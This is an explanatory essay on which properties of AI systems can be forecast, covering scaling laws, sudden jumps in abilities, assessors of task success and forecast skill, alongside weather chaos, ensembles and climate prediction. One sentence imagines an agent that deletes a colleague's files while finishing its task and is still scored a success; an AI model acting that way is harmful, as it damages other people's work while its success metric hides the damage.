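# Which properties of AI systems can be predicted reliably, and which are as hard to forecast as the weather

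## What is being predicted, and what counts as a reliable prediction?

An AI system is predictable to the extent that people can work out in advance how well it will perform and what it will do. Some properties are much more predictable than others. Before training a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, engineers can often estimate closely how well it will guess the next word of ordinary text. They have far more trouble estimating which tasks it will be able to do, what steps it will take during a job lasting several hours, or how bad its worst answer in a million will be.

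### How developers build and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the network goes through an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

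Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that the developer kept out of its training data. It is the average of −log p over the tokens in a sample of that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most other techniques in modern AI only harness what the simple process of pretraining produces.

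A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use, when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers measure pretraining loss before any of this happens, so predicting that loss does not by itself predict these gains.

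Researchers test what a finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They may also run it as an agent, in a loop where the model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and software carries out the action and returns the result before the model chooses again. The sequence of actions and results is called a trajectory. A benchmark score also serves as a prediction of how the model will perform in later use, but it often predicts this poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

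### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) is the standard statement of the idea that the same model can be predictable in some respects and surprising in others. The predictable part is the loss, which falls along a smooth curve as developers increase model size, data and computation together. All three have to grow because too little of any one limits the improvement. The curve is described by a fitted formula called a scaling law, and it held over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations.

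Specific abilities did not improve steadily as models grew. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at all sizes below 6 billion weights and 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models, the share of attempts that solved a programming problem hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

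Some of these cases are stronger than others. The programming jump is small in absolute terms, and the addition jump covers a thirteenfold increase in size, so it may look abrupt partly because there are no models in between. Ganguli and colleagues did not know when or why jumps happen. Their informal impression was that jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not rare. Their intuition was that an ability can appear suddenly while the loss changes smoothly because any one task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over, much as a single day's weather varies more than a seasonal average.

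Surprises also come from two sources other than model size itself. One is that people can type anything into a model. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found inputs that made it discuss any subject. To show how a model might have an ability nobody has examined, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They stressed that nobody should use a language model this way. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score designed for this purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

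A model's output can also be surprising, even when the input is fixed. One AI assistant, asked to say something offensive, instead listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. But the toxicity of generated text, averaged over many samples, rose smoothly with model size. So a harmful property, like the loss, can change smoothly as models grow. Toxicity and loss are both averages over very many cases.

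Ganguli and colleagues argue that developers release models whose behaviour they cannot fully foresee because the predictable part is enough to justify the investment. A developer can calculate how much it will cost to reach a given loss, and a business such as a search engine profits from the model's average performance, so it need not know which queries the model will answer badly. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2023), likewise called such precise prediction unusual in the history of software and a powerful tool for driving investment. Scientific interest and prestige also motivate developers. By early 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had counted nine more models of GPT-3's scale from developers around the world, and they expected many more despite the risks. That forecast has held up well. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train, whereas the *International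 AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions.

### The parts of a prediction

After training a model, a developer might ask what loss it would have reached with ten times the compute (the amount of calculation spent on training), what score its successor will get next year, what it will do next in the middle of a task, or what its worst answer in a million will be. Each question has a target, which is the thing to be predicted, and an extrapolation variable, which is the quantity along which the prediction extends beyond the data. Each also has a forecast horizon, which is how far along that variable the forecast still beats a simple rule, called the baseline forecast.

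| Target | Extrapolation variable | Unit of the forecast horizon | Possible baseline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at ten times the compute | Training compute | Multiples of compute | Same loss as now |
| Score next year | Calendar time | Months or years | Same score as now, or the recent trend continued |
| Next action | Task length | Steps | The commonest action in similar situations |
| Worst answer in a million | Number of queries | Queries | The worst answer seen in testing |

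Horizons in different rows have no common unit. A tenfold increase in compute can't be compared directly with a year, so the rows can be compared only by measuring each prediction against a baseline. The last row also shows that an average can reveal little about an extreme. Suppose a single query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a particular bad answer, which is that answer's elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the answer 99 times out of 100, but a million queries will produce it about ten times.

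The forecasts in the first two rows also rest on different assumptions. Predicting the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute is a conditional forecast, because it assumes given values for the inputs. Predicting the score a model will reach by next December is a calendar forecast, which also requires predicting those inputs, including how much the company will spend, how many chips it will get, and how much its methods will improve.

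Planners usually need forecasts by date, but trends over time can change without warning. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, plots these losses against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months. A forecast from a scaling law could still have been right, because it gives the loss for a stated amount of compute and a stated training method, while a trend over time combines growth in compute with improvements in training methods.

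### Calibration, the Brier score and forecast skill

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 70% right or wrong, so probability forecasts have to be judged over many occasions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks, a forecaster who answers "60%" for every task is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing which tasks to assign to the model.

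The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

B = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

where fₜ is the probability given to event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, illustrate it with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The first line below is their case, and the second shows an overconfident forecaster of the same coin:

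- Forecast 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21
- Forecast 0.9: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

A forecaster who knew nothing and always answered 50% would also score 0.25. Forecasting the true probability gives the best average score for this coin, so people have a reason to state what they believe.

Whether 0.21 is good depends on how hard the problem was. Meteorologists deal with this by comparing a forecast with something trivial, such as "the same as today" or the long-run average for the date. The improvement is the forecast skill:

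forecast skill = 1 − B / B(baseline)

It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and negative for a worse one.

The choice of baseline can change how good a model's predictions appear. Zhou and colleagues report an experiment on a competition in which AI agents had to complete navigation tasks. A statistical model predicted success from the features of each task and the identity of the agent, with a Brier score of 0.148. The forecast skill of these predictions is 0.67 against a baseline that always forecasts the most common outcome with certainty (Brier score 0.453), 0.40 against one that forecasts the overall success rate for every task (0.248), and 0.16 against one that forecasts each agent's own past success rate (0.176).

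Forecasts of a quantity need baselines too. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index, which condenses a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 stood at 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 the following March. A forecast of no change from GPT-5 would have missed by 8.6 points. A straight line from o3, at 147.1 in April 2025, through GPT-5 would have missed by 3.1. A line through GPT-5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6 two weeks before o3, would have missed by only 0.2. A single near-perfect forecast may therefore depend more on the choice of starting point than on the method.

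### Predicting which case will fail

Most published figures on AI performance are averages, but a user needs to know whether a system will handle a particular question. Zhou and colleagues centre a research programme, which they call Predictable AI, on this problem. They imagine six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys properly. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can check the route or the weather and know when not to travel. Two others fail in no pattern that a simple rule could capture. The average is the same for all six, so a passenger can't use it to tell which journeys are likely to fail.

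The remedy they propose is an assessor, a separate model that estimates before the system runs whether it will succeed on a given case. They define unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any assessor of a given kind can achieve:

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here p̂ is the assessor's forecast of V, the quality of the outcome, for a case i, a system s and a user u; v is the quality actually observed; and S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score. The minimum is over all assessors that stay within some limit on data, features or computation, so unpredictability in this sense depends on that limit. For example, a car may be unpredictable with any rule that uses one input but easy to predict with a rule that uses two.

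Assessors have worked on real models. In one study that Zhou and colleagues describe, a small assessor screened data-formatting tasks meant for GPT-3. Rejecting every task with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. In another study, an assessor used ratings of each question's demands on 18 scales to predict the results of 15 language models, including GPT-4o and o1. It gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, and 81% of the time on kinds of task missing from its training data. Unaided people do much worse. When the economists Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict an AI's successes, the participants assumed that what is easy for a person is easy for the AI, and their average Brier score was about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

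A predictable system isn't necessarily a good one, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The programme also doesn't aim to forecast everything a system does. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, but doesn't need a list of its turns, and people often want a generative model precisely for outputs they could not have foreseen. A coarser target is easier to forecast, but somebody must decide beforehand what counts as a good outcome. If the definition covers only whether an agent finished its task, an agent that deleted a colleague's files along the way still counts as a success.

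Even the best assessor makes some errors. Zhou and colleagues use "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from chance, such as whether another driver will suddenly swerve. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, such as not knowing that a car performs poorly in fog, and more data or a better method could reduce it. With language models, some of the chance is deliberate. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

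The expected Brier score can be divided exactly into chance and avoidable error. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The overconfident forecaster of the coin had an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.21 was chance and 0.04 was avoidable error. Anyone can estimate p for a coin by tossing it more times, but an agent's week-long task in a changing setting may happen only once, and then we can't tell from a bad score whether the forecaster was ignorant or unlucky.

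## Why can the climate be forecast further ahead than the weather?

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and climate is the statistics of many such states. A forecaster in June cannot tell whether it will snow in Stockholm on 14 January, but can say confidently that January will be colder than June. Small errors in today's measurements grow until they ruin a forecast for a particular day. They affect a forecast of an average over many days much less, because the average depends mainly on things that change slowly or on a known schedule, such as the height of the sun, the temperature of the oceans and the composition of the air.

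### How small errors grow

In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, published a model of just three equations in which two almost identical starting states evolve into completely different ones. The equations contain no randomness, so the whole difference comes from the tiny gap at the start. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. While the gap is small it grows roughly exponentially, and Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, write it as

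δ(t) ≈ δ₀ exp(λt)

where δ₀ is the initial error and λ the rate of growth. If Δ is the error at which the forecast stops being useful, solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks, so a much longer forecast requires a far smaller initial error. If errors double every three days, an error that starts at 1/32 of its maximum reaches the maximum after five doublings, or about 15 days. By then the forecast is no better than a realistic state of the atmosphere picked at random. Halving the initial error to 1/64 of the maximum extends the forecast by only three days. Extending it by 30 days would require an initial error about a thousand times smaller. These figures are approximate, since growth slows as the error nears its maximum.

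According to *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, the three-equation model showed that predictability is finite, but not how long it lasts in the real atmosphere. The familiar two-week limit came from Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in more realistic models. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, cited later models in which errors doubled every two to four days.

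In this simple kind of chaos, though, a forecaster who could make the initial error small enough could predict as far ahead as they wanted.

### Why finer measurement brings diminishing gains

In 1969 Lorenz made a stronger claim about fluids with motion on many scales, such as the atmosphere, where a cyclone 1,000 km across contains clouds and each cloud contains many small eddies. He proposed that two slightly different states of such a fluid become as different as randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". He presented the idea to a wider audience in a 1972 talk, where he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People now use "butterfly effect" for sensitive dependence of any kind, so *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) uses its title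 as the name for the stronger claim.

The limit exists because errors grow faster in smaller features. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double in about three days, errors in a cloud double sooner, and errors in an eddy sooner still. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) imagines a forecaster with perfect observations and a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide. The model treats the air in each box as uniform, so the only initial error is the missing detail inside the boxes. It predicts cyclones accurately for seven days.

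Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to finer detail. The forecast then lasts longer by the time this finer error takes to grow to the size of the old one. If errors grow twice as fast after each halving, the first halving adds three and a half days, the second adds one and three-quarters, and the total is

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days

The table compares this with simple chaos, in which every halving of the error adds the same three days.

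| Number of halvings | Horizon in simple chaos (days) | Horizon in Palmer's example (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 16 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 37 | 13.99 |
| No end | No limit | 14 |

The factor of two in growth rates is only an illustration. In the standard theory of turbulence, which Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1941, an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over. If the gains shrank by that ratio, the total would be about 19 days. The total is finite for any constant ratio below one.

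In a turbulent fluid, the exponential formula holds only for errors smaller than the speeds of the weakest eddies. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second with turbulence that starts at a scale of about a kilometre. By their formulas, the smallest eddies move at roughly 6 centimetres per second and turn over in about three thousandths of a second. Errors at that scale grow so fast that predicting one second further ahead would require an initial error about 10¹³⁷ times smaller. Random molecular motion would disturb the flow by far more than that.

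Simulations show how small errors could spread through the real atmosphere. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a conventional physics-based model, ICON, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In the most detailed version, with grid boxes 2.5 km wide, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The growth began in storms and heavy rain. Waves and the outflow from cloud tops then carried the errors outwards, and after about two days they were growing at the usual rate for errors in large weather systems.

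Selz and Craig also varied the initial uncertainty in coarser versions of ICON. Reducing it from today's level to about a tenth lengthened the forecast horizon steadily, as in simple chaos. Below a tenth, the gains shrank and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. That figure depends on their definition of a useless forecast: one whose error energy had reached a quarter of its maximum. In other simulations, the limit was around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, so "two weeks" is a rough figure. Measurement errors currently limit forecasts more than the butterfly effect does, as Sidik (2023) explained in *AI meets its match*, so better measurements can still improve forecasts.

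### The limit has no general proof

Weather models solve approximate versions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. Nobody has proved that these equations in general have the limit Lorenz described. In 2024 Palmer connected this question with another unsolved problem, whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. Mathematicians using AI have since solved that problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proved that a fluid initially at rest and driven by a smooth force can develop unlimited speed in a finite time. Two months later Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that a fluid's speed can also become unlimited without any external force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

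These proofs show that certain special flows break down. Lorenz's claim is about how errors spread through ordinary turbulence, so the proofs do not establish a limit on weather forecasts. Charlie Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, had told Quanta Magazine (2026) that many people expected such breakdowns to exist but to be unstable, "so we never see them".

Results on uniqueness come closer to Lorenz's claim. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) contains a computer-assisted proof that a single starting flow can have infinitely many continuations. *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions* (Hou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of result without a computer. For these flows, even perfect knowledge of the present would not be enough to predict the future. But each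 starting flow has a point where it is not smooth, and neither proof shows that ordinary atmospheric states behave this way.

Even without such a proof, there is a practical limit to forecasting if errors grow faster at smaller and smaller scales, down to the smallest that anyone could hope to measure. Palmer, Döring and Seregin concluded from simulations and operational forecasts that this probably holds for disturbances much smaller than weather systems but much larger than the scales at which viscosity smooths out the flow.

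### Hindcasts that stay accurate for a month

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural network trained to predict the weather on records from 1979 to 2015, and tested whether better starting states would have let it predict the weather of 2020. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process many times, fitting first two days of weather and then longer and longer periods.

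They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of the year, fitting 14 days of weather each time. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days. In those forecasts, the predicted pattern of highs and lows matched the real one well enough to meet the usual threshold for a useful forecast until day 27.5, and the resemblance was still statistically significant on day 33. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

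These runs are hindcasts, meaning predictions of weather that has already happened. An ordinary hindcast uses only information available at the starting time, so it is a fair test of a forecasting method. Vonich and Hakim instead chose each starting state using the weather of the following weeks, which no forecaster could have known. They present the results as proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem. A forecaster could apply the average of all their adjustments without knowing the future, but adding it to the recorded states reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjustments specific to each case.

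Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the difference.

A further reason for caution is that none of the six AI-based weather models Selz and Craig tested, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. They gave the models the same tiny disturbances as ICON. In some models, the disturbances grew slowly from the start, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In GraphCast and several others, there was fast early growth, but it came from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, not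 from storms. The likely cause is that the models were trained on estimates of past weather with errors about a thousand times larger than the test disturbances, so they had no examples of how such small disturbances grow.

Vonich and Hakim interpret this differently. Their hindcasts matched the real atmosphere for a month, so they conclude that its large-scale patterns must be predictable for at least that long, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on them. If so, a model can leave those errors out with little loss of accuracy.

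The hindcasts are not conclusive. GraphCast is chaotic, so a slight change to its starting state can greatly alter its forecast for three weeks later. A procedure that adjusts the starting state using the known outcome can therefore compensate for disturbances that reached the large scales after the forecast began. Accurate forecasts made in real time, using only the observations available at the start, would be much stronger evidence.

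### Ensembles and decisions based on probability

Forecasters cannot know the exact starting state, so they run the model many times from slightly different starting states. Palmer gives 50 runs as a typical number. This set is called an ensemble, and its spread is an estimate of the uncertainty. If 30 of 50 runs produce heavy rain, the raw forecast is a 60% chance. Forecasters can then correct that figure using the record of past forecasts.

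The ensemble's spread differs from day to day because errors grow faster from some states than from others. Lorenz's 1963 model is a simple example. Its state circles one of two centres and switches between them at irregular times. A small cluster of starting states may stay together for a whole circuit, but one that starts close to where the paths divide soon splits between the two centres. The real atmosphere is likewise sometimes predictable for more than two weeks and sometimes for less, and an ensemble gives advance warning of which to expect. Palmer, Döring and Seregin describe the real butterfly effect as intermittent and say that ensembles can reveal when it is about to matter.

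Varying the starting state does not account for errors in the model. Clouds and small mountains are often smaller than the model's grid boxes, so modellers represent their effects with approximate formulas. Since 1999 they have increasingly added random variation to these formulas, because many arrangements of cloud can fit the same large-scale weather. Even so, the forecasts in an ensemble often differ too little from one another, especially about ten days ahead, so a forecaster who trusts the ensemble completely will be overconfident.

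Relief agencies used to wait for an extreme event before sending food, medicine and shelter, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Now, Palmer writes, they weigh costs against benefits beforehand, set a threshold probability, and send supplies when the probability from an ensemble forecast exceeds it. Suppose that acting early costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of damage if a flood comes. Acting then pays on average whenever the chance of a flood is above 25%. If an agency acts when the probability is just above this threshold, no flood will come about three times in four, but that doesn't mean the decision was bad. The method depends on the forecasts being calibrated. If floods follow only 10% of forecasts that give a 30% chance, the agency will waste money by acting on them.

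### Predicting the climate

After a few weeks, the runs in an ensemble differ from one another as much as states picked at random for that time of year. Forecasters can then predict only the distribution of those states, which is the climate. Lorenz divided climate prediction into two kinds. The first concerns the order of events in time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second concerns how the statistics would respond to a changed condition, and his example was a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. This forecast is conditional because it does not include a prediction of when the carbon dioxide will double.

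A modeller can predict the effect of doubling carbon dioxide without predicting each storm along the way, by simulating many years with the present amount and many with twice as much, then comparing the averages. Storms add noise to these averages, but the noise shrinks as the sample grows. For example, suppose the daily temperature somewhere varies with a standard deviation of 5°C and the extra carbon dioxide warms the place by 2°C. The warming would be hard to detect from a single day, but the average of 100 independent days has a standard error of only 0.5°C, so the difference would stand out.

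Predicting next winter is harder because the order of events matters again. The daily and yearly cycles repeat and are easy to extend, but Lorenz noted that the predictability of everything else, including averages, must eventually fall to zero. It may fall much more slowly for averages over longer periods. He suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. How far ahead daily weather can be predicted depends mainly on how fast small errors grow, while for climate it depends mainly on how long large errors take to reach their maximum.

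Slow parts of the climate system can keep forecasts useful for longer. Sea surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather above it, so a forecaster can assume that an unusually warm patch of ocean will last for some time. The best forecast is then the average weather that accompanies such a patch, instead of the long-term average for the season. It remains more accurate than the long-term average for as long as the ocean temperature is predictable and affects the weather. In 1975 that effect was hard to measure, because the weather over a given ocean pattern varied far more than the average weather differed between patterns.

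Ice sheets change even more slowly. Lorenz remarked that anyone could almost certainly make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age would not have begun. This forecast would look impressive compared with an average over ice ages and warm periods, but it would be no better than a forecast of no change.

Long spells of similar climate may also occur without any slow component to cause them. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has only one possible set of long-term statistics, or climate, and intransitive if it has two or more, in which case chance may determine which one lasts forever. Both kinds of behaviour occur in laboratory experiments with rotating pans of fluid. An almost intransitive system, which falls between the two, keeps one set of statistics for a long time and then switches to another. Some scientists had conjectured that the Earth is such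 a system, with ice ages and warm periods as its two climates, but Lorenz did not know whether they were right.

Long-lasting states make the near future easier to predict, but the effect of a changed condition harder to predict. A modeller might simulate a century with doubled carbon dioxide and find it warmer than one without the doubling. If the system can stay warm or cold for several centuries, carbon dioxide may not have caused the difference. To rule this out, the simulations must run for longer than such states last. In 1975 this was impractical, because the large models ran at most about 100 times faster than real time, so a simulated century took at least a year. Lorenz suggested holding the ocean temperature fixed to remove one source of slow variation, but this works only if carbon dioxide does not affect the climate through the ocean.

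A larger sample cannot correct a mistake in the model. Lorenz's example was a set of formulas relating the sunlight the Earth reflects to its temperature. Scientists had fitted these formulas to measurements from the present warm period, so the formulas might not hold in an ice age. Many current climate models still use formulas without random variation for processes smaller than their boxes, and Palmer thinks this contributes to the models' long-term errors, some of which are substantial.

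## How accurately can training loss be predicted?

AI developers can often predict a large model's pretraining loss closely by measuring small models and extending the curve, even to a thousand times the compute, provided that the large model uses the same training method. Similar forecasts for reinforcement learning have so far reached only two or three times the measured compute. Both kinds of forecast assume a given amount of compute, much as Lorenz asked how the climate would respond to doubled carbon dioxide without asking when it would double. Forecasts of the loss a company will have reached by a given date can fail badly because methods and spending change.

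### A formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. It is above zero because even a perfect model could not always predict which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these added losses are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

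Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model they trained with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about one in seven, as a geometric average. Most of that loss is E, which no amount of compute removes. The rest shrinks slowly, since halving the size penalty takes a model nearly 8 times as large and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens.

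Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla. Ten times as much compute, split equally between model size and data, lowers the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.86. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81. Because these reductions are small, a forecast error of 1% matters. For Chinchilla, it is about 0.02, more than a quarter of the reduction from the first tenfold increase.

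### From small runs to a large one

A developer who wants to predict the loss of a large model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Fix the recipe, which includes the network's design, the mix of training text, the way the software splits text into tokens, and the held-out text for measuring the loss.
2. Train many small models, varying size and number of tokens separately. Hoffmann and colleagues used models of 70 million to 16 billion weights and 5 to 500 billion tokens.
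3. Try several settings for each combination of size and tokens, and keep the run with the lowest loss, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) does. Otherwise a badly chosen setting can look like an effect of size.
4. Search for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two, used an error measure that gives outliers little weight, and started the search from many different guesses in case it got stuck.
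5. Test the fitted formula on larger runs that played no part in the fit.
6. Find the N and D that give the lowest predicted loss for the available compute, and train the large model once.

A mistake in the second step can skew the whole forecast. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best when the decline ends at the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and estimated the losses for shorter training from measurements taken partway through. Those losses were too high, so the analysis underestimated how well a model can do with less data, which contributed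 to the advice to increase size faster than data.

The corrected advice was to increase model size and training data equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind had trained Gopher, its model with 280 billion weights, on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used about the same compute. That difference is most of the improvement that a tenfold increase in compute would have brought. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks. In one of the three analyses used to choose Chinchilla's size, the largest runs used 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the recommendation held at about 190 times the compute of those runs.

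That success confirmed the advice about allocation more than the exact formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods disagreed on details, and the formula put the best size for Gopher's compute at 40 billion weights, well below the 70 billion they chose. But the loss given by the formula differs by less than 0.01 between those two sizes, so the loss near the optimum is much easier to predict than the best size.

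The coefficients are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed many of the original measurements from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.817, A = 482.0, α = 0.3478, B = 2085 and β = 0.3658, and judged the original margins of error implausibly narrow. The table gives the loss each set of coefficients implies for four models.

| Model | Loss, 2022 coefficients | Loss, 2024 coefficients |
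|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute, shared equally | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| A thousand times Chinchilla's compute, shared equally | 1.778 | 1.863 |
| Chinchilla's compute, with a tenth of the weights and ten times the tokens | 1.958 | 2.031 |

The two versions' predictions differ by 0.037 for Chinchilla and by 0.085 at a thousand times its compute. The thousandfold increase would lower the loss by 0.16 according to the 2022 coefficients, but by 0.11 according to the 2024 ones. The last row matters to developers who want a small model that is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they often train such models on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per weight that minimise the loss for a given training budget. The resulting increase in loss in the last row is only 0.02 with the 2022 coefficients, but nearly 0.06 with the 2024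 ones.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to runs that used less compute and comparing its predictions with the results of runs that used more. The formula predicted poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

The coefficients also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula, with α and β set equal, to runs on C4, a public collection of web pages. Its coefficients give a loss of about 2.02 for a model of Chinchilla's size and training length. That model isn't necessarily worse than Chinchilla, because some text is harder to predict.

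Changes in training method can be harder to account for when predicting loss than changes in training text. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tested it only in small runs might reject it. Climate formulas fitted only to the present warm period have a similar weakness.

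### GPT-4's predicted loss and coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer successful extrapolation. The engineers used a simpler formula,

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c plays the part of E. They fitted it to models trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its partial results. The final loss, measured on OpenAI code that was not in the training data, landed close to the curve.

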